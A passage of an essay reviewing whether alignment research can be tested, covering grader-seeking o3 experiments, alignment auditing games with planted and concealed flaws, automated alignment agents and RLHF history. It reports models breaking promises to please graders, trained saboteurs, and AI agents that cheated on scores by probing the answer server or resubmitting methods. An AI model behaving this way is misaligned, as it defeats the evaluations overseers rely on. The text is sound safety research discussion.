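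Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run without safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew as training went on. When neither party was the grader, the gap between them changed little.

They then turned to honesty. In one test the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then can't finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. This is how often each copy broke its promise:

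| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two columns together show that much of the trained model's honesty depended on what it thought would earn a reward. The column where the grader rewards honesty would, on its own, suggest that training had made the model more honest, since it kept its promise 91% of the time instead of 76%. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), says a good score "no longer separates aligned models" from models that will behave badly in new situations.

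The method also worked on models whose leanings were already known. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method mostly told them apart, though the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 for the other, compared with 2.

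The o3 results show that ordinary training can produce the problem Karnofsky described, but the released version of o3 may not have broken its promises this often, because the results come from one training run, mostly short tasks, and versions without safety training.

They also count against the strongest pessimism, because two kinds of model that look the same on ordinary tests could be told apart. But the method is much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their recipe extensively before it gave reliable results, so if they found no gap in a new model, they wouldn't know whether the model was fine or the recipe was wrong. A more capable model might also notice the implanted beliefs and hide its reaction to them.

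### Adding up imperfect evidence

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that if no single test can settle whether a system is aligned, settling it with many imperfect tests is harder than it looks. They are mainly concerned with plans to have AI agents do most alignment research, but much of their argument also applies to human researchers. They imagine a research programme that ends in an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be scheming, which the developer then uses to decide whether to deploy the system.

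A capability researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a system would act against people's intentions in a situation where it could do serious harm, but can't safely put it in that situation to find out. Alignment researchers therefore have to use proxy tests, which are stand-ins for a property that nobody can measure directly. These tests include honesty evaluations, signals from inside the network, and experiments on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw.

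Somebody then has to judge what the proxy results imply about the real question. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also fuzzy, because it is hard to define a bus, but people get it right. ImageNet relied on easy judgements like this. People are much worse at judging what research implies. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely but wrongly accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether.

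Even if every individual judgement is right, the pieces of evidence may not be independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the system has a 50% chance of scheming, and each paper is certain to be reassuring if it isn't scheming and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. Ten independent reassuring papers would lower the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whether or not the system was scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, roughly ninety times higher, even though each paper is correct given the theory it assumes.

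In most sciences, later work corrects errors like these. Physicists gave up the aether after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, and their earlier belief in it had harmed nobody. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, a company may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Charlie Griffin, also of the UK AI Security Institute, makes the related point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely learn from outcomes.

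This argument is much stronger for future systems than for current ones. Companies see how their deployed models behave every day, and they can fix most of what goes wrong. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but expects conceptual research to be harder to check. The argument is also weaker if each AI system is only slightly more capable than the last, because a wrong verdict is then more likely to lead to a small failure that people can learn from.

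Shared errors would be less of a problem if separate teams with different methods checked one another's results, as they did after ImageNet. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. By the same kind of calculation as for the 10,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the share of papers in the field that cite such a check is 27.8%. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. This seems too strong for ten papers that Navaie alone classified, and a paper can't cite a replication that came out after it did. A study of at least 30 papers, with a second person classifying them, is under way. Nine of the ten papers in the pilot did discuss their own limitations properly.

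### The cost of a false success

Every test sometimes gives the wrong answer, and in capability research this is usually tolerable. If the 2012 ImageNet result had been a fluke, other laboratories would have failed to repeat it, and the field would have lost perhaps a year or two. Companies that built products on it would have noticed that the products didn't work. The field actually made the opposite mistake by rejecting neural networks for too long, which delayed a useful technology.

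| | Capability research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| The field wrongly accepts a method | Products disappoint and people find out why | People may deploy a dangerous system and learn of the error from the damage |
| The field wrongly rejects a method | A useful technology arrives late | A method that could have prevented harm goes unused |

A false success in alignment is worse partly because it can stay hidden. A method that only teaches a system to please its grader would still produce a helpful, well-behaved product, and people would reasonably conclude that the method had worked. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* compares this to testing a candidate for dictator by first making them mock dictator of a small town. The candidate may behave perfectly while the townspeople can still fight back, but nobody learns how they would act with an army until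 the candidate has one. According to the essay, a theory of alignment will eventually have to work on the first attempt that really matters.

False success also weakens the argument from precedent. When sceptics accepted neural networks, this was good evidence that the networks worked, because the sceptics had run the experiments themselves and could see when a network failed. A long run of reassuring results could persuade alignment sceptics even if the systems were not aligned. A funder who backs a failed capability programme loses roughly the cost of the programme, but one who backs an alignment programme that falsely appears to succeed may help persuade people to deploy something dangerous. Alignment research may still be worth funding, since people may deploy dangerous systems anyway and would know less about them without it. But the funder has a strong reason to pay for attempts to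 refute the programme as well as for the programme itself.

### Other engineers certify the absence of failure

Aviation may seem to be a counterexample, since aircraft makers also have to show that something won't happen, and flying is very safe. Their design target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through test flights alone would take three billion flight-hours without a catastrophe, so engineers rely on analysis. They list the ways an aircraft can fail, estimate how often each part breaks, and add backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours.

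Navaie admires this approach but doesn't think that alignment researchers can copy the number. They have no long record of past failures to calculate rates from and no well-defined list of ways to fail, and the behaviour of their systems keeps changing. An AI system might also behave better when it is being inspected, which aircraft parts don't do. For the comparison with aviation to hold, researchers would need a nearly complete list of what can go wrong, failure rates that carry over from one model to the next, and safeguards that fail independently. Independence is especially doubtful, because a system that can deceive one safeguard may be able to deceive the others.

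Medicine is a more modest precedent. Drug trials can't cover every kind of patient, and regulators approve drugs without proof that they never do harm, then withdraw them if problems appear. Navaie uses clinical research as a model for this reason, and proposes standards that would make safety claims easier to check without certifying that any system is safe. Withdrawing drugs after approval works because the harm usually comes one patient at a time, so the same approach would work for AI only if dangerous failures also started small.

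### Misbehaviour in current systems is visible

Some evidence suggests that they do start small. Current models often misbehave openly, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that they often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Developers are also getting better at predicting misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a later model in the GPT-5 series write the next reply. They then compared how often the model misbehaved in these replies with how often it misbehaved in real use. The method is meant for unreleased models, but the models in this study were already out. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the actual rates, and worked retrospectively for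 three earlier releases. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

The predictions were good: predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. Because the conversations were real, the models also suspected a test about as rarely as they do in normal use, which partly solves the Volkswagen problem for everyday chat. But the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model, largely because many of the rates had hardly changed. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, so in a million daily uses, one could occur about 30 times a day and still fall below it. They say developers still need stress tests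 for rare and severe failures.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* holds that the misalignment seen so far is the easy version because it is easy to verify. This is hard to refute, since a search that finds no hidden misbehaviour may have missed it. But not everything in current models is visible. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity picked up signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Visible misbehaviour is reassuring only if the dangerous kinds will keep appearing in mild forms first, even in systems that are good at predicting what people will notice.

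### Proofs might replace tests

Navaie notes that the possible inputs to a general-purpose AI system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests could be complete. A mathematical proof, however, can establish that something never happens across infinitely many cases. If alignment can have a decisive test at all, it might therefore be a proof, which sceptics could check line by line.

To prove that an AI system is aligned, somebody would first have to define mathematically what it must never do. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that nobody can specify an AI system's objectives completely and correctly, and that the real question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". This is a serious objection to proving that a system is aligned in every respect, but a weaker one to narrower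 guarantees. People who disagree about most things could still agree that an AI system shouldn't disable its own monitoring, and a proof that it never would do so would be valuable by itself. That proof would still need a precise definition of "disable" that covers persuading an employee to switch the monitor off.

A proof also applies to the real world only to the extent that its assumptions hold. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* points out that Newtonian mechanics made very good predictions for centuries but would send a spacecraft off course at close to the speed of light. A theorem about an AI system would need a description of the system and its surroundings that remains accurate when the system gains new abilities.

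Agent foundations and Christiano's heuristic arguments are attempts to supply some of the missing definitions and methods. The difficulty of testing alignment is therefore a reason to value such work, even though it weakens the comparison with neural networks. Success would still be harder to recognise than it was at ImageNet, because sceptics could accept that a safety proof is valid and still dispute whether its definitions capture their concerns.

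## Proxy tests for alignment progress and the dispute over them

Nobody knows all the hidden flaws in an ordinary AI system, so nobody can say what share of them a safety test has found. Researchers can get around this by deliberately giving a model a flaw and asking someone else to find it. The researchers know what the flaw is, so they can check the answer, and supporters of alignment research can reply to pessimists that the field can build its own tests.

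In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks of Anthropic wants to organise a whole branch of alignment research around such tests. Marks contrasts alignment with the design of network architectures, where everybody knows that progress means predicting text more accurately with the same computing power. Alignment researchers who try to explain their field's goal usually end up listing exceptions. Marks thinks this makes it hard to train newcomers and to tell which research bets are succeeding, so the field relies on the judgement of a few senior people who disagree with one another.

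Proponents of an approach called Pragmatic AI Safety had similarly argued in 2022 that machine learning advances once somebody turns a goal into a metric, because people can then compare methods and notice small improvements. One of their examples was ImageNet, where a better score predicted better performance on many other vision tasks. They also thought that somebody worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that was still useful in 2022, but might have built a dataset that was. If they are right, a patient funder may do better to pay for tests than for solutions.

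### The auditing game

Alignment auditing means investigating an AI system for behaviour or goals that its developers didn't intend. In Marks's proposal, one team trains a model organism with a hidden flaw. An auditing agent, which is an AI system with a set of investigative tools, then questions the model and tries to name the flaw. Researchers run the agent many times with a particular tool and many times without it, and score the tool by

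value of the tool = (success rate with it) − (success rate without it)

According to Marks, auditing researchers should build tools that raise the success rate of audits on a standard set of models. Some researchers compare a model with an earlier version of itself to see what training changed, and judge their methods by whether the differences look right. Marks would instead have them ask whether the comparison helps an agent discover that a model trained on insecure code has become misaligned in other ways.

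The first auditors were people. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade a chatbot's answers during training, and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. But the same people couldn't repeat the test once they knew the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to keep recruiting new ones.

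Researchers can have AI agents play the same game as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one agent that solved it in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea. When researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. A third held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person then had to read many suspicious transcripts.

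These numbers are less reliable than they look because Anthropic had developed the first agent on the same game it used for the test. Marks calls this "a massive no-no" and says more games are needed, but they are slow to build. By one estimate in the comments on Marks's post, the model in the original game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though a second one of similar quality might take only 1.5 to 3 months.

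### 56 models with planted flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues, who include Marks, have since built many more games. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They trained each behaviour into an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, using either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or invented documents that describe it. Because the models often revealed the behaviour when asked, the researchers also trained them not to reveal it, using either a milder or a tougher method. They used every combination, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

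The auditing agent, a small Claude model, investigated each one 16 times with each tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing the openings | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with a second AI writing the prompts | 53.2% |
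| Forced first words for the model's answers, with a second AI choosing them | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that probes models in long conversations | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The score depends heavily on how well the agent uses a tool. In two thirds of their runs, agents that could give the model raw text to continue never did so, but this became the best technique once a second AI did it for them. Tools can also mislead the agent. Models that researchers had pushed towards honesty often reported misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

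These results seem to count against the claim that interpretability is already the best way to audit a model. On the easiest models, which were taught from documents and had the milder training against confession, tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the tougher training, they lowered it by about four percentage points. Still, cutting funding for interpretability on this evidence would be hasty. In one model, which cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, an interpretability tool picked out activity related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent still asked generic questions and missed the flaw. A better agent might have followed the clue. According to Anthropic, interpretability tools had also been key to winning the 2025 game.

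A more serious problem is that the ranking of tools changes with the models. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest models. On the hardest, which learned from conversations and had the tougher training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve lowered it. Unlike ImageNet's ranking, which didn't depend on the scoring method, this one depends on how the flaw got into the model. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of model best resembles future systems.

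One commenter on Marks's post had expected most methods to work either nearly always or almost never on a given model, and so cared little about whether a tool raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. Some individual cases fit this prediction. The agent rarely caught the models that were positive only towards Anthropic's researchers, but with the tool that makes a model write the user's messages, it caught one version in 15 of 16 runs and another in 14. The models had invented users who mentioned working at Anthropic. If progress mostly comes in jumps like this, an average over 56 models is a poor summary of it.

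### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Several commenters doubted that success at finding planted flaws would carry over to natural ones. One commenter would hesitate to call a new model aligned even if the audit had found the planted flaw every time, because a system that works against its auditors will exploit whatever they fail to measure. Another noted that current models are bad at keeping secrets, so simple questioning works better on them than it would on the systems people worry about most. Sheshadri and colleagues accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a flaw that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find.

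Marks shares the worry, and suggests also testing auditing agents on models whose natural flaws were discovered after release. For example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on coding tasks. This would help, but it would miss flaws that stay hidden in ordinary use. An auditing agent's training data may also include descriptions of the famous cases.

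An audit that flags every model is useless, so a test of auditing also needs models that have not been trained to sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the other two. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result covers only the crudest kind of threat.

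Auditing games do well on most of the conditions for a decisive test. The players can agree on the rules beforehand, other laboratories can repeat the games, and failure does little harm. But the games fall short, as TD-Gammon did, on closeness to what people want, because a sceptic can say that planted flaws are a special case. They are therefore better at exposing weak methods than at certifying good ones. If a tool can't find a planted flaw, there is little reason to trust it with flaws that nobody knows about.

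### AI agents that optimise alignment scores

Once alignment research has a number to improve, AI agents can work on improving it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weak model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI system more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

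PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

where the best possible score is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI agents worked on methods for judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, then reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, neither of which they had worked on. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and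 made coding performance worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no improvement beyond chance. Anthropic describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full write-up it had scored 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. The correct answers were on a remote server, which told an agent only its overall score. Agents worked out some of the answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. On the coding task, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, the agents ran the program. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. The cheating occurred even though Anthropic had chosen the problem because it was unusually well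 suited to automation, and its designers had worked hard to make it resistant to cheating.

Even with better security, researchers can calculate PGR only if they know the correct answers, and people who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves often won't. They can test a method on problems whose answers they know, but must trust that it also works on the others. A higher PGR also means that the strong model does its task better, which is as much a gain in capability as in alignment. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that the distinction between alignment research and capability research has lost most of its meaning, and metrics like PGR make it easy to see why.

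### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), addresses some of these weaknesses. In it, AI agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each trial had about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a search could last up to 48 hours.

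Chen and colleagues measured each problem with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. Because the geometric mean multiplies the fractions together, a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. The agents never saw the test questions or any part of a further benchmark.

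The best methods improved the score on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When checked with Petri, they also scored better than the original models on almost every problem and at almost every conversation length. However, when agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. This is evidence that an agent can raise a single metric without fixing the problem, and that doing so is harder with several different metrics at once.

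For comparison, the study recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and it mainly shows that trying many things is better than trying one. In a fairer comparison, 30 searches that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

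The improvements may have weakened the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged them, but their check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The monitors also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

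In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had found a set of about 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

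Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research of the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues, and that they haven't tested whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Agents also can't work on failures that are too new or rare to have a benchmark. And a model that has learned to please its grader, as o3 did in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, could do well on many benchmarks at once.

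The two studies give funders a reason not to commit long-term funding to problems that already have a good metric. Agents can now search for solutions to those problems in days. They cost $4 an hour in Chen and colleagues' study, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from generating ideas to designing evaluations. Deciding what to measure takes longer, and Ngo thinks it would be a mistake to turn that work into a search for metrics.

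### Ngo's case against metrics

In a comment on Marks's post, Ngo called "Numbers-Go-Up Science" an oxymoron. He argued that the greatest scientific advances introduce new concepts, which can't be compared with the old ones on a common scale. Somebody would nearly have had to invent the theory of evolution to predict which puzzles in biology it would solve. Ngo also argued that if physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to improve, they would have missed most of the progress that followed, because they had no idea which numbers mattered.

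Ngo also rejects the complaints that Marks started from. He argues that newcomers to alignment should be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it would make them confidently wrong. He cites machine learning as a warning, since its researchers tried to improve metrics instead of looking for deep explanations of how their systems think. He thinks this is why alignment is such a serious problem.

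Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, but replies that Ngo has given no reason to think this one is bad. As a general test of insight, Marks proposes that somebody who claims to understand something new should be able to solve a problem that nobody else can. The physicists of 1945 proved that they understood the atom by producing a far bigger explosion than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Researchers don't have to choose the problem in advance, since they may learn what an insight is good for only after they have it.

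The history of neural networks partly supports both Ngo and Marks. As Ngo argues, a field that funded only work that improved benchmark scores would have dropped neural networks in 2005. A benchmark contest did finally settle the argument in 2012, although Marks concedes that it came long after the main ideas. This history suggests that metrics are useful for recognising success but a poor guide to whom to fund before then.

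Ngo suggests instead that great researchers can judge the quality of their own work. This has the same weakness as Hinton's advice to follow good intuitions, because a funder can't tell from outside who the great researchers are. Another commenter objects that alignment is mainly an engineering problem, since the goal is to build AI systems with particular properties rather than to gain understanding for its own sake. If so, the comparison with Galileo and Darwin doesn't quite fit, and a rough metric that catches some bad methods may be worth having before anyone has a deep theory.

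However, Marks's answer is weaker for alignment than for physics. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but an alignment researcher who solves a problem no one else could solve will usually have solved a proxy for the real one, such as an auditing game. Sceptics can still dispute whether it is a good proxy.

### Which long-horizon bets could get a decisive test

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Some aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats. A larger part resembles normal science, in which people judge ideas by experiment or mathematical proof even when no single number measures progress. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy.

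This makes the dispute between Ngo and Marks narrower than it seems. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because its mathematics and predictions could be checked. The same goes for evolution. Ngo's examples show that good theories don't need a metric in advance, but the theories he cites were all eventually tested against evidence. Long-horizon research can go without a metric for decades and still end in a decisive test if it leads to predictions.

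Ambitious interpretability meets this condition. If researchers claim to have explained how a network produces some behaviour, they can alter the parts involved and see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. Carlsmith describes researchers doing this with a model that worked backwards from a desired answer and then presented its steps as honest reasoning. Such experiments could settle whether an explanation is right, but it would be harder to settle whether it is complete, because a correct account of one mechanism doesn't rule out another that nobody has looked for.

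Progress on Christiano's heuristic arguments, the focus of the Alignment Research Center he founded, can also be measured, even though the work is mathematical. If a network does something dangerous on one input in ten million, a tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has about one chance in a thousand of seeing it. A method that reasons from the network's weights might estimate the rate without seeing a case. Researchers could check the estimate on a small network by running billions of inputs and counting the dangerous outputs. If the method were reliably more accurate than random testing with the same amount of compute, sceptics would find that hard to dismiss, though they could still doubt that it would work on a large model.

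An earlier programme of Christiano's is harder to test. It concerns "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it knows even where people can't check the answer. Carlsmith classes the original work as conceptual, and Chen and colleagues cite the problem as an example of one that is hard to supervise. But Carlsmith notes that ideas about deceptive AI systems also began as pure theory, and researchers can test some of them now that models are capable enough. A programme that can't be tested today may therefore become testable as AI advances, even without progress in the theory.

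Agent foundations is furthest from a decisive test. Carlsmith's list of conceptual work includes attempts to define agency and to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical claims that one hasn't yet proved or refuted. Mathematicians can check the resulting theorems, but a correct theorem about idealised agents may have nothing to do with the networks that companies train. To show that the work applies to those networks, researchers would have to use it to make a prediction about them that other approaches don't make, and then confirm it. Carlsmith expects that building safe superintelligence will require some conceptual research, so the lack of a test is a poor reason to abandon it. But without a test, agent foundations could make real progress for years and a reasonable sceptic would be unable to tell.

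## How earlier safety research bets have fared

Some safety research is now old enough that its results, along with the history of neural networks, can help show whether slow safety work deserves patience. Chatbot makers adopted learning from human feedback within a few years. Two of the teams best known for trying to explain neural networks completely have turned to more modest goals, and agent foundations research has lost its main institutional home.

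### Learning from human feedback

A programmer can easily write a reward for Pong because the game keeps score. Writing one for scrambling an egg is much harder, and a robot trained on a rough approximation may score well without making edible eggs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people show what they wanted by choosing between examples. The researchers thought that communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards solving misalignment. Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

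The method runs three processes at once. An agent practises a task. From time to time a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on its predictions as if they were a score. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, the method takes the chance that the person prefers the first clip to be

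exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted reward for one clip is 1 point higher than for another, people are expected to choose it 73% of the time. If it is 2 points higher, they are expected to choose it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. Because the reward model scores most of the agent's behavior, people had to look at less than 1% of it.

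Christiano and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn familiar tasks without seeing the real reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. The seven Atari games DeepMind had used in 2013 were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Q\*bert. On Enduro, a driving game, it beat a similar agent that could see the score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing other cars.

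The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. At the US minimum wage, the human judgement for one Atari game would cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing, so the objection about expense no longer held. But the method could fail when all the comparisons came from the start of training instead of throughout. In that case, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

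Christiano wanted to apply the method to language models by mid-2018. By his own account he was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5, and OpenAI's team finished its first such project in 2019. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. With the same training, a 175-billion-weight model's answers were preferred to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists it among the well-known early applications, along with DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude. ChatGPT came out five years after the 2017 paper, compared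 with 26 years between the backpropagation paper and ImageNet.

### Whether chatbots vindicated it as alignment

The evidence that human feedback makes models useful is about as clear as the evidence from ImageNet that neural networks work. Whether people prefer an answer is close to what a company selling a chatbot wants to know, and rival companies also got the method to work. Human feedback also made models better at doing what users asked, which is alignment in the most modest of the three senses that Jha, Svarc and Bagiński distinguish.

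The same evidence is weak when applied to the worry about highly capable systems. A person's preference for one answer over another shows only that it looked better, and the method trains models to produce answers that look better. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users, and traced the flattery partly to extra training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues give similar evidence, although they used graders that scored coding tasks, not people choosing between answers.

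Christiano expected the simple version of training on human feedback to run into trouble where people can't judge the consequences of what a system does, or where a system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. He saw it as a first step towards methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. On this view, progress in human feedback should not be treated as progress in alignment, and the test is whether the later steps work. One commenter suggested that it might have been better if the method had failed obviously while models were still weak, because companies would then have had to build something that scales.

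### The charge that it sped up capabilities

A harsher criticism is that the work made the problem worse. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, one critic argued that human feedback was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the critic guessed that this was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano disputes nearly every step of this argument. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy for ordinary people to talk to, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He believes training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that other people would have developed training from human feedback sooner or later. His "wild" guess is that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent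 in that period, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Another commenter pointed out that if the work did little harm because somebody else would have done it anyway, it also did little good for the same reason. Christiano answers that getting the basic method early was valuable in itself, because researchers can't study how it fails, or build anything better on top of it, until it exists. This seems right, but it leaves open whether a little extra time for safety research was worth having a little less time before powerful AI. Nobody has measured either effect.

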